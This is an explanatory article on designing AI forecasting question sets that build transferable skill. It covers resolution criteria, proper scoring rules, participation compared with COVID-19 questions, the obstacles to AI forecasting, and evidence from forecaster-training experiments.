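# Designing AI forecasting questions that build transferable skill

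## What is a forecasting question set, and what can it teach?

A forecasting question is about a future event or quantity, and has a date and written rules that settle the answer. People answer with a probability, or with a range if the answer is a number, and an organiser scores them once the facts are in. A question set is a group of forecasting questions that an organiser chooses to go together. The AI Digest, a publication on AI progress, put a set about 2025 to 421 people. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, they forecast scores on five benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems), the risk levels OpenAI would assign to its own models, the combined revenue of three AI companies, and the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's biggest problem.

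Most organisers build question sets to get good forecasts. A set can also work as practice, like a book of chess problems. It succeeds as practice if the people who worked through it do better on AI questions they have never seen.

### Who asks and who answers

Metaculus is an online platform that combines forecasts from thousands of people into a single "Community Prediction". Good Judgment Inc. runs a public forecasting site, Good Judgment Open, and certifies its most accurate participants. Hypermind, a French company, runs prediction markets and prize contests, some on AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, studies forecasting. It convenes panels of experts and skilled forecasters on subjects such as AI, bioweapons and nuclear risk (*About FRI*).

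Domain experts and superforecasters appear often in this work. A domain expert specializes in the subject of the question and may or may not have a record as a forecaster. A superforecaster is a generalist with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Most superforecasters earned the label by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Good Judgment owns "Superforecaster" as a trademark.

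### The parts of a question

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of 339 experts, a question about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous math problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each one. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) includes the full text of the question.

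The event is that AI solves one of the problems or "substantially" assists in solving it. The deadlines are the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040, and panelists gave a probability for each. The source is the Clay Institute. Under the resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding the answer, the question resolves yes if the institute credibly reports a solution by AI, or by humans who testify to substantial AI help. Help is substantial if most of a panel of five specialist mathematicians agree that the AI-assisted part was original, important and probably out of reach without AI. Without a credible report, the question resolves no.

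Small print like this can matter more than the mathematics. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also worked on the panel study, explained his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He looked up the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Rules*, which allow a prize only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. A yes by the end of 2027 would therefore need a solution published by the end of 2025. He put the probability of a yes at 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

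By September 2026 OpenAI had announced a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (European Mathematical Society, 2026) called a milestone in the history of mathematics. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that he had found it with the company's AI, Claude. Neither solution can be two years old by the end of 2027. If the organisers read their criteria as Mayland did, the 2027 question will resolve no, more than a year after AI did what most people would think the question is about. On a looser reading, a statement by the Clay Mathematics Institute short of a prize would be enough for a yes. The institute posted an update on the Prize Problems on 4 December 2026,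 so the choice of reading could decide the outcome.

Operationalization means turning a vague idea into something people can check, and two operationalizations of the same idea can lead to different answers. On Metaculus, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) covers the same seven problems, but it requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together. That fits "substantially assist" but fits poorly with "operating independently".

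The Metaculus version also has a different answer format: forecasters give a date, and the middle of the community's range was December 2035. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by the users clearthis and Caracoa, is a yes-or-no version with a deadline of July 2025 and a community forecast of 1%. Other questions require a number. The format affects how much people can learn from the answer. In Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026*, 293 people forecast whether AI would score above 85% on a test of very hard mathematics. It resolved no, as it would have whether the best score was 10% or 84%. People in the AI Digest survey forecast the FrontierMath score itself, so each could compare their forecast with the final 40.7%.

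Question writers can check a question by asking whether a genuine clairvoyant, shown the question, could tell definitively whether the event happened. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* credit this test to Tetlock. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" fails because there is no agreed way to tell one kind of AI goal from another. The advice is to replace such a question with several narrower, testable ones.

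Even a narrow question can need a page of rules. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a prediction market question for the end of 2026, has rules that bar systems that submit many answers and keep the best. The rules also cap computing costs at what a human would charge for the same work and name Eli Lifland as final judge. Sometimes the rules still don't settle the answer, and the organiser annuls the question, withdrawing it without an answer or a score. That happened to one of the four parts of Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, a 2026 question group with 143 forecasters.

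### Scores and honest probabilities

The best-known score for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over all questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25. Picking probabilities at random scores about 0.33 on average, as Metaculus pointed out in an analysis of its own AI questions.

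(Some papers count the squared gap for "yes" and the squared gap for "no" and add them up. As the algebra in scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules* makes plain, this doubles every score, so a constant 50% earns 0.5. Anyone comparing Brier scores across papers has to check which version the authors used.)

The gap is squared because a scoring rule should give people no reason to report a probability they don't believe, and some natural-looking rules fail at this. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, a forecaster who honestly says 17% scores 0.72 on average, while one who says 5% scores 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

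A proper scoring rule is one under which people get their best expected score by stating what they believe. The Brier score is proper. Take someone who really thinks an event has an 80% chance:

| Stated forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

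In general, if a forecaster believes the probability is p and states q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on q, and it reaches its minimum of zero when q equals p.

The second term, p(1 − p), is unavoidable. On events with a true probability of 30%, even a forecaster who always says 30% will average a Brier score of 0.21. A mediocre score may therefore mean poor forecasters or hard questions, so scores from different question sets can't be compared directly.

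Metaculus uses another proper rule, the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. It penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the score by 0.009 if the forecaster is right and lowers it by 2.3 if the forecaster is wrong.

Calibration measures how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the events a calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely occur. Calibration is valuable, but it doesn't require insight. If half the events in a set happen, someone who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who gives some of those events 90% and the rest 10%, and is right about those rates, is equally well calibrated but gets a better score of 0.09.

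Calibration also takes many questions to measure. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance on each of about 80 questions, luck alone typically moves the share that come true by five percentage points either way. It takes roughly that many questions to tell with some confidence that events the forecaster calls 70% likely happen only 60% of the time. A single result shows very little about anyone's judgment, which is the clearest reason to use question sets.

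### Informing, measuring, teaching

Organisers want question sets for at least three purposes: to inform a decision, to measure skill, and to teach. Suppose one question is whether AI will cause a global catastrophe by 2100, and another is what the top score on some coding benchmark will be next month. A government deciding how strictly to regulate AI would find a good answer to the catastrophe question very useful. But the people who answer it today will not find out how they did in time to learn from it, and nobody can rank them by it. The benchmark question will resolve within weeks, but it may not matter to any decision.

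Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, treat this as a trade-off between rigor and relevance, and recommend a mixture of questions whose weaknesses offset each other. They call rapid feedback on accuracy a prerequisite for learning. One method they propose for questions about the distant future is intersubjective scoring, which scores people on how well they predict other people's judgments. For example, two teams of strong forecasters could each predict the other's median answer to a question about 2040 and learn within days how close they came. But this feedback teaches them about other forecasters, and Karger and colleagues concede that two teams may agree because they share a misconception.

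Fast feedback from real events can also mislead forecasters. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the section held only 15 problems, so 33% was five of them, and that the four best earlier models had together solved three. A forecaster who concludes from the headline number alone that the experts badly underestimated AI may well over-correct.

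Measuring skill also has different requirements from teaching it, even when every question resolves quickly. Metaculus hides the Community Prediction at the start of many tournament questions so that people can't score well by copying it, but a learner might gain from seeing where the crowd disagrees. Metaculus also typically gives less weight to questions whose answers tend to move together, because they count the same luck twice, but a run of closely related questions may be exactly the practice a learner needs. Good Judgment Open compares each person's Brier score with the community's average. *Scoring Rules*, an overview on the Alignment Forum, objects that this encourages people to answer only where they think they know more than the crowd. They probably have the least to learn from those questions.

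A forecaster can score well on the Millennium question without learning much about AI. If it resolves no at the 2027 deadline, Mayland's 2% forecast scores 0.0004, where lower is better, while a forecaster who foresaw the Riemann proof and said 90% scores 0.81. Mayland earned his score by reading the rules carefully, which is a useful habit in any tournament but is different from knowing how fast AI is improving at mathematics.

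### Near and far transfer

Transfer is improvement on questions other than the ones a person practised. Near transfer is improvement on similar questions. For example, someone who practises forecasting this year's scores on one coding benchmark gets better at forecasting scores on another, or next year's scores on the same one. Far transfer is improvement on different kinds of questions, as when practice on benchmarks improves forecasts of AI companies' revenue, new laws or accidents. The difference is one of degree, so a designer has to say in advance which questions count as near and which as far.

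A forecasting method can carry over to a new question without producing an accurate forecast there. Mayland's forecast for driverless taxis started from a base rate (how common something has been so far), which was about 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips in late 2024. He judged that this share was doubling every year, so he forecast 2.2% for 2027 (three doublings) and 17.3% for 2030 (six). Many people in the AI Digest survey forecast revenue in the same way, starting from $4.7 billion and assuming it would double or triple each year. The survey's median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The starting figure was out of date, but Epoch AI calculated that even tripling the corrected figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, because revenue had grown about 4.8 times in a year.

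Extending a trend is easy to teach and applies to almost any AI quantity. Recognizing when growth is about to depart from its trend is harder, and a question set made up only of benchmarks with steady trends would give people no practice at it. Karger and colleagues proposed training forecasters on games such as Battleship, hoping to instill habits of questioning that "travel well across superficially different domains", but their proposal is not evidence that this far transfer happens.

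## Have AI questions drawn fewer skilled forecasters than pandemic questions, and why?

A question set can only train the people who answer it, so participation matters. No source cleanly compares how many skilled forecasters have answered AI questions and pandemic questions. Forecasting platforms do show how many people answered each question, and those counts only partly support the impression that skilled forecasters flocked to COVID-19 and have mostly stayed away from AI.

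### How many people turned up

Two Metaculus questions posted nine days apart in January 2020 drew forecasters at different rates. *How many people will die as a result of the 2019 novel coronavirus*, by Jgalt (2020), drew 546 forecasters in the nine months before it closed, or about 60 a month. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, by Anthony (2020), was still open in October 2026 and had drawn about 1,800 forecasters in almost seven years, or about 22 a month.

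Two pandemic questions that isinlor posted in 2020 were unusually popular. *How many new cases of COVID-19 in the 2nd quarter of 2020?* had 97 forecasters, and *How many deaths related to COVID-19 will be reported* had 42. The number of forecasters varies even more among AI questions. Metaculus listed 24 AI questions on one page in June 2026, with anywhere from 3 to 1,900 forecasters each and a median of 55.

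The Good Judgment Open question *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025) was about a contest in which AI systems solve abstract puzzles. The table lists it with some of the others.

| Question | Asked by | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| First weakly general AI | Anthony, on Metaculus | about 1,800 |
| Best score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles before 2027 | Metaculus | 755 |
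| COVID-19 deaths in 2020 | Jgalt, on Metaculus | 546 |
| Top-ranked language model, end of September 2025 | Good Judgment Open | 128 |
| COVID-19 cases, second quarter of 2020 | isinlor, on Metaculus | 97 |
| COVID-19 deaths reported by the WHO in 2020 | isinlor, on Metaculus | 42 |
| Winner of the 2025 ARC Prize | Good Judgment Open | 23 |
| Deaths from infectious disease five years after human-level AI | Metaculus | 14 |
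| Nationalization of an AI company before 2030 | Metaculus | 3 |

Good Judgment Open shows each question's number of forecasters next to a site average. The ARC Prize question had 23 forecasters, compared with an average of 136 for questions in their first six months, and a companion question about the winning score had 17. The question about the top-ranked language model, which came from the healthcare company Roche, had 128, compared with an average of 154 for older questions. Four or five questions are too few to settle anything, but AI questions seem to have been a little less popular than the site's usual subjects, and the specialized ones much less popular.

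Two Metaculus tournaments allow a closer comparison because they overlapped in time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) ran from December 2020 to May 2023 with a prize pool of $50,000. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that between 25 and 100 people answered each of the questions that had resolved by June 2023. The pandemic tournament, which Metaculus ran with the Virginia Department of Health during the Omicron wave of 2021–22, attracted 129 people to 60 questions, or about 25 to 30 per question. Most of its questions were open for only three weeks, which left little time for latecomers. Even so, the AI questions each had at least as many forecasters as the pandemic ones.

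Other COVID-19 projects were no bigger. For *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures* (2022), Codi, Luk and colleagues ran monthly surveys in the first half of 2021. They emailed all subscribers to Metaculus and Good Judgment Open and got 404 participants, 333 of them from Good Judgment Open. That site had nearly 40,000 forecasters when it took on COVID-19 work in 2020, according to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), so fewer than one in a hundred took part. Fortune (2020) reported that Hypermind's COVID-19 vaccine market, which offered real-money prizes, had between 100 and 120 traders about two months after opening.

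The crowd of forecasters on COVID-19 questions seems to have come because of the emergency. A Metaculus question on the number of US measles cases in 2026 had 25 forecasters, and one on global COVID-19 deaths in 2025 had 71, which are ordinary numbers for an AI question too.

### How many of them were good at AI

None of these counts separates superforecasters from new users. The pandemic studies that selected people for skill had very small groups. McAndrew (2020) held four rounds of forecasting on COVID-19 vaccines between June and September 2020, with at most nine trained forecasters from Metaculus and eight experts. For the 2021 surveys in *Chimeric forecasting*, McAndrew, Codi and colleagues (2022) invited 16 infectious-disease experts.

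Good Judgment's superforecasters were paid to work on both pandemics and AI. Open Philanthropy lists $75,500 to the company for COVID-19 forecasts, $150,000 for forecasts on H5N1 bird flu, and $231,000 for a review of the risk from power-seeking AI. The three contracts were for different kinds of work, so the amounts don't measure effort per question. But at least one large funder was willing to pay as much for skilled forecasters' work on AI as on disease.

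A bigger crowd also may not have helped. Prieto found no relationship in the AI Progress tournament between the number of people forecasting on a question and the accuracy of their combined forecast. He suggested that 25 people may be enough to get most of the benefit of a crowd.

The crowd's accuracy was still disappointing. Prieto used a log score, where higher is better and a forecast that treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely scores zero. The tournament's combined forecasts averaged 0.701, compared with 2.17 across all of Metaculus's resolved numeric questions. Prieto suggested that the AI questions may have been harder, or that they may have attracted less effort or less able forecasters. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

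One earlier result hints that who was forecasting affected the scores. In late 2019 and early 2020, Metaculus put an earlier series of AI questions to a mix of its top forecasters and AI safety experts. They averaged 1.766 on the same kind of score, much closer to the site's norm. But the questions were different, and only 11 of the resolved ones required a numerical answer, so they may simply have been easier.

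The published numbers don't allow a useful comparison with COVID-19 accuracy. *What will the Metaculus community average log score be*, a question by DanielFilan (2020) about the site's COVID-19 forecasts up to January 2021, resolved at 0.108. That looks much worse than Prieto's figure for AI forecasts, but it describes the plain Community Prediction, while Prieto's figure describes a version that Metaculus weighted by track record, at the moment each question closed. The two sets of questions also differed in difficulty. Metaculus researchers Mühlbacher and Scoblic found that the site's combined AI forecasts clearly beat simple baselines, with a Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions.

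Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher who commissioned forecasts of AI benchmarks from Hypermind, later remarked that the forecasters seemed weak on AI questions, or else hadn't tried hard enough. Training might fix the first problem, while the second calls for better pay or more interesting questions. As a check, Steinhardt had also consulted some very good forecasters who specialized in AI, and the pace of progress surprised them too.

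In 2026 Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, still considered finding accurate forecasters on AI questions one of the field's big challenges. He said typical experts and superforecasters had both underwhelmed him on AI capabilities, usually because they expected too little progress. The institute is now searching its expert panel for the best AI forecasters.

The field lacks people who have shown that they are good at forecasting AI, which is a narrower problem than a shortage of forecasters. AI questions can attract hundreds of people, including some with excellent general records. Some good AI forecasters may already be on the platforms, but nobody can recognize them until enough AI questions have resolved.

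### What the pandemic gave forecasters to work with

Pandemic forecasters had official numbers to start from. In April 2020 Good Judgment Open (2020) asked whether the United States would have 200,000 or more new cases in any seven-day period between October and December. The question's text included the World Health Organization's count of 193,171 for the first week of April. A newcomer could see at once that the threshold was slightly above a level the country had already reached, and could then focus on autumn. The question closed on 7 October, seven days into the forecast period.

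The supply of COVID-19 data was mostly dependable. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will JHU CSSE's COVID-19 dashboard remain open and maintained through 2020-12-31?* (2020) gave a 99% chance that Johns Hopkins University would keep its dashboard going through 2020, and it did. After the WHO stopped publishing daily situation reports in August 2020, Good Judgment Open (2020) switched its questions to the WHO's online dashboard.

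Pandemic forecasters could also consult the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a shared archive of forecasts from more than 80 computational models for US cases, hospitalizations and deaths. Someone with no training in epidemiology could start from a model's forecast and consider what it had left out, such as a holiday or a new variant. McAndrew and colleagues matched their main questions to the Hub's definitions as closely as possible so they could compare people directly with models. In the 2021 surveys, the human crowd was about as accurate as the models' combined forecast. The crowd's median forecast missed weekly deaths by 7% on average and weekly cases by 33.5%, compared with 10% and 32.8% for the models.

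Pandemic questions could also give forecasters quick feedback. Codi and colleagues asked about events one to three weeks away and emailed participants their results when the data came in. Leaving out questions about variants, the crowd's average error was 39% in the first monthly survey and between 9% and 26% in the next five. Participants may well have been learning, but the study had no comparison group, and cases and deaths were falling for much of the period, which may have made the later questions easier. The improvement was also uneven, and the largest error on cases, 73%, came in the fifth survey.

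The crowd forecast virus variants poorly, missing their share of infections by 57% on average and by 153% in the last survey. Codi and colleagues suggest that people could learn to forecast cases and deaths because they had related signals to watch, but had few such signals for variants. If that is right, even a pandemic question is hard to learn from when there is little data. The researchers call for experiments to test the idea, which their surveys could not confirm.

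How quickly a pandemic question resolved depended on what it counted. isinlor's question about 2020 deaths used the number the WHO had reported, and it resolved on 9 January 2021 at 1.80 million, against a community forecast of 1.51 million. Jgalt's question was about how many people would actually die, and it did not resolve until May 2022, at 5.08 million, against a community forecast of 2.04 million. Jgalt's version is closer to what most people would want to know, but anyone who practised on isinlor's got their answer sixteen months earlier.

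Finally, officials wanted answers to the pandemic questions. Virginia's health department helped to run the Omicron tournament. In *Forecasting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Open Philanthropy invited medical and public health professionals to suggest questions to superforecasters. Codi and colleagues put the crowd's predictions into monthly reports for health officials. Having officials who will use the forecasts makes a question worth answering and helps a writer choose what to ask, but there is little sign that it attracts many forecasters, since Virginia's tournament drew only 129 people.

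### Why AI is harder to practise on

In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023), Nuño Sempere explained why forecasting methods that had worked in geopolitics might work less well for AI. Sempere had tried using them on AI and belongs to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records.

The first reason is slow feedback. In October 2026, the Metaculus question on when the first general AI system will arrive had 1,900 forecasters, and their median forecast had moved from February 2033 to November 2030 since June. They have had plenty of news to react to, but the question hasn't resolved, so they can't yet learn from its result.

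Sempere also worries that short-term questions teach bad habits. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice for the next month but may be bad advice for the next decade. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year. There is about a 67% chance (0.98^20) that it won't happen within twenty years, and until it does, a forecaster who always says 0% will have a better record than one who correctly says 2%.

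Brier scores only slightly favor a forecaster who correctly gives a disaster a 2% chance each year over one who gives it 0%. In a year without the disaster, the 2% forecaster scores 0.0004 and the 0% forecaster scores a perfect 0. If the disaster strikes once in fifty years, their averages over that period are 0.0196 and 0.0200. (Under the log score, the 0% forecaster's penalty would be infinite.) A practice set that covers only calm stretches of AI progress could therefore train people to expect calm.

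The things people want to know about AI are also hard to define. Sempere's colleague Misha Yagudin knew of at least five ways to operationalize human-level AI. Even a technical quantity like the number of calculations a dollar buys, which matters because AI training uses so many of them, can be measured in different ways. Calculations can be more or less precise, and some people count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation while others count two. The dollars are hard to measure too. Sempere gives the example of an AI company that raises a billion dollars from Nvidia and Microsoft and then pays it back to them for chips and data centers. COVID-19 also had measurement problems, as the two death counts show, but it had an official count.

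In 2023 many of the AI numbers were also missing, or scattered across papers and company announcements. Sempere wanted someone to systematically collect the price of computing, the size of models, benchmark scores, and the number of organizations within reach of the largest training run. Without a series of past values, a forecaster has no trend to extend and no base rate to start from.

Sempere complained that AI questions rarely informed decisions. The first few questions in the AI Progress tournament were about the number of papers on language processing that would appear by 2030, the software industry's share of the US economy in late 2030, and the price of graphics chips. Probably nobody needed the answers to make a decision. He suggested asking whether particular safety research programs would succeed, or whether a funder would renew its grants to safety organizations. He conceded that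 these might be worse forecasting questions because they are harder to resolve cleanly.

The rest of Sempere's list is about forecasters' working conditions. Platforms pay little or nothing, so forecasting is a hobby, and people leave as their careers advance and their time becomes more valuable. Staff leave too, and a project often ends when the person running it leaves. Metaculus's scoring at the time rewarded people for answering many questions, which discouraged long research on any one. Scoring people against each other also discourages them from sharing what they know.

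These conditions can't by themselves explain a gap between AI and pandemic questions, because COVID-19 forecasters used the same platforms under much the same rules. But they probably do more harm in AI forecasting. A forecaster could learn something about COVID-19 in one month and use it the next. Someone who quits after a year may never see the result of a three-year AI forecast, and the platform loses whatever they had partly learned.

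Prizes also work poorly for long-running questions. In the AI Progress tournament, Metaculus told entrants that some questions, usually those running longer than two years, would resolve only after it had judged the contest and paid the prizes. The prizes therefore could not depend on whether those forecasts were right. Sempere describes another problem with questions about the most dramatic outcomes. If a prize would be worth little in a world where AI had made everyone very rich, people who want the prize have an incentive to bet against that world, whatever they believe.

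### Technical knowledge and experts' time

AI questions also require knowledge that many good forecasters lack, although it isn't always knowledge of how AI works. The ARC Prize question offered six large AI companies and "another organization" as answers. The final crowd forecast gave 29% to OpenAI, 28% to "another organization", which was correct, and the rest to the other five companies. Teams entered the contest through Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, and had to follow its rules, including conditions on licensing their work. Knowing who enters Kaggle contests was more useful than knowing which company had the strongest model. A careful generalist could have learned who enters them in an afternoon, but only 23 people answered the question.

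Deep knowledge may matter more for longer forecasts. Sempere quotes the programmer Dan Luu's review of futurists' old predictions, which found that the more accurate futurists understood their subject thoroughly and tended to learn from their past errors. Those who applied one big idea to everything did poorly. This is suggestive at best, because Luu compared a small number of prominent people who differed in subject as well as method. Knowing the field also doesn't prevent surprise, as Steinhardt's AI specialists show.

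People with that knowledge have other things to do, and the AI Progress tournament offered them little money to forecast instead. Its $50,000 comes to about $450 for each of Metaculus's 111 questions. If 25 to 100 people had shared that equally, each would have received between $4.50 and $18 per question. That is too little to motivate an AI engineer to spend an evening forecasting, so any who did presumably did it for fun, for status or out of concern about AI.

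No study has measured how many AI experts stay away for lack of time. Infectious-disease modelers are a useful comparison because they were extremely busy in 2020, and few of them took part in the vaccine forecasts either. AI experts do answer forecasting questions when someone recruits them directly, as the 339 members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel have. Rosenberg argues that ordinary platforms don't reach the experts policymakers rely on, and that paying those experts directly often works better.

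### What has become easier since 2023

Data have improved the most. Epoch AI relaunched its collection of benchmark results in early 2025, and the collection became the most visited page on its site that year. Epoch AI also tracks the construction and power use of large data centers, partly from permits. Forecasters can now often find past values for these quantities in minutes.

AI companies now release models so often that short-term questions have become practical. Good Judgment Open asked which organization would lead a ranking of language models at the end of September 2025, and asked again for mid-November. The AI Digest's survey for 2025 was open when OpenAI announced its o3 model, so *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) could compare forecasts from before and after the announcement. This pace begins to resemble the pandemic's monthly rhythm, at least for benchmarks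 and rankings.

Public interest has grown too. The ARC-AGI-2 question drew 755 forecasters, more than Jgalt's COVID-19 question, and the AI Digest survey drew 421 respondents without being part of a tournament. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project reports that the 2025 respondents were about right on benchmarks, underestimated revenue, and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. The organizers have repeated the survey, and respondents to the new one can read those results before they answer. However, respondents could skip any question, so the survey may leave people without practice on the topics they find hard.

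Prediction markets have brought in more attention and money, but they suit only part of the problem. Rosenberg points out that they give people poor incentives to forecast distant or very unlikely events and give traders a reason to keep their arguments to themselves. A learner may therefore see a price move without ever finding out why.

Decision-makers seem more interested than they were. Rosenberg, who runs his institute and so is not a neutral source on its influence, says that its forecasts have informed AI companies' safety policies and US national security officials, though most of the details are confidential. In one public case, he says, a forecasting tournament's prediction that most existing AI benchmarks would soon be too easy helped inspire Open Philanthropy's program of grants for better ones.

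A question writer can't change what AI engineers earn or shorten the wait until 2040, but can partly address several of Sempere's hurdles. The writer can include the latest value and its history in the question, as Good Judgment Open did with the WHO's case count. The writer can also choose a quantity that someone already publishes and name a substitute in case the publisher changes it. This happens with AI data too. The ranking behind the language-model question changed its layout in May 2025, and Good Judgment Open had to specify which leaderboard it would use. An organiser can set resolution dates that fall before the prizes are awarded, score people in teams to give them a reason to share what they know, and ask fewer questions so that each gets more thought.

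Asking the same question every month gives people the feedback they need, but Sempere warns that a bundle of very similar questions can be dull to forecast. The question about the language-model ranking had 128 forecasters for September 2025 and 67 for November. Boredom may explain the drop, but forecasters may also have had less time to answer or found the outcome too easy to predict. By the end, the November crowd gave Google a 93% chance of staying in first place.

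## When does forecasting skill carry over to new questions?

Monthly questions give people feedback, but people can learn from it only if there are regular patterns to learn. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how badly experts can judge, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses who judged very well. When they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together, they expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition but found that they mostly agreed.

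### Regular patterns and a chance to learn them

In their account, skilled intuition is pattern recognition. Nurses in neonatal intensive care can sometimes tell that a baby is developing an infection before any blood test comes back positive, because they have seen the same signs in other babies. This works only if the signs predict infection and the nurse has had enough cases and good enough feedback to learn them.

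People can build skill by learning patterns that are only probable. Poker players, for example, can learn to recognize a favorable bet even though they will lose many of those bets. Stock picking probably doesn't offer such patterns, because the price already reflects any useful public information. Long-range political forecasting doesn't either. Tetlock spent years collecting experts' long-term forecasts and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein concluded that the task itself was impossible.

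AI questions vary widely in how much past data and feedback they offer. Someone forecasting next month's top-ranked language model has a long list of past rankings and will soon know the answer. Someone forecasting an AI company's revenue has only a few years of figures, and growth may suddenly speed up, as it did in 2025. Someone forecasting the arrival of human-level AI has no past cases, and no result to learn from until it happens. AI also changes quickly, which makes old patterns less reliable. A review that Kahneman and Klein cite found that expertise develops more easily when the material stays the same, as it does for people who judge soil or livestock.

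In some environments, people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor whose predictions about which patients would develop typhoid came true because he was infecting them. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues and didn't wash his hands. People who practice on AI questions from a calm period could make a milder mistake by learning to answer no to any question about a dramatic event.

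Expertise also varies between tasks within a field. Auditors who are good at checking accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. By analogy, practice forecasting AI benchmark results might help with other benchmarks but do little for forecasts of AI laws.

But Kahneman and Klein were writing about judgments that come to mind without effort. Forecasters in a tournament can take an hour, look up a base rate and do some arithmetic. A teacher can explain those methods, and the best experiments on forecasting tested whether teaching them helps.

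### What an hour of training achieved

The Good Judgment Project was the research team that Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered in the IARPA tournament. It randomly assigned volunteers to training or no training, then had them all forecast the same pool of geopolitical questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of 2011. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, in which 199 questions closed. About 1,600 people took part in this arm of the study in the first year, all with at least a bachelor's degree.

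The online training took about 45 minutes. One version, on probability, taught people to start from how often similar events have happened, average several estimates when available, extend trends, and watch for overconfidence. Another taught them to imagine different scenarios, use decision trees, and avoid mistakes such as predicting too much change or giving probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

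The table shows average Brier scores for people who worked alone, on questions open for at least a month. It also includes superforecasters, who worked in teams, for comparison. The original scores add the squared errors for both "yes" and "no", so the table shows half of each score.

| Group | Forecasts from first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, no training | 0.220 | 0.200 | 0.155 |
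| Year 1, scenario training | 0.205 | 0.200 | 0.145 |
| Year 1, probability training | 0.200 | 0.180 | 0.145 |
| Year 2, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Year 2, probability training | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Year 2, superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Forty-five minutes of probability training improved scores by 0.01 to 0.02. That is a good gain for the time, but fresh information made a larger difference. Between the first week and the last, scores improved by 0.055 to 0.10, whether or not people had been trained.

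The project continued the experiment for two more years, with lessons that never took more than an hour. Trained forecasters scored about 10% better than untrained ones in the first year, 12% in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. The groups were fairly small by the fourth year, with 131 trained and 102 untrained people in the analysis.

The benefit of training lasted through forecasting seasons of eight to ten months. It's harder to say how long the benefit of a single lesson would last, because people could reread the material and the project revised it every year.

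In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of ten principles they had used. Forecasts that relied on comparison with similar past events were more accurate than the rest. Using principles about politics, such as considering the main players and the influence of international norms, was not linked to higher accuracy. Forecasters chose which boxes to tick, so this doesn't prove that the comparisons made forecasts more accurate, but it suggests starting a short lesson with them.

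A later analysis casts some doubt on the training effect. In *Individual foresight*, Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed data from all four years, with 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions. They object that the project's Brier score ignored the days before a person's first forecast, so people could score better by waiting for more news.

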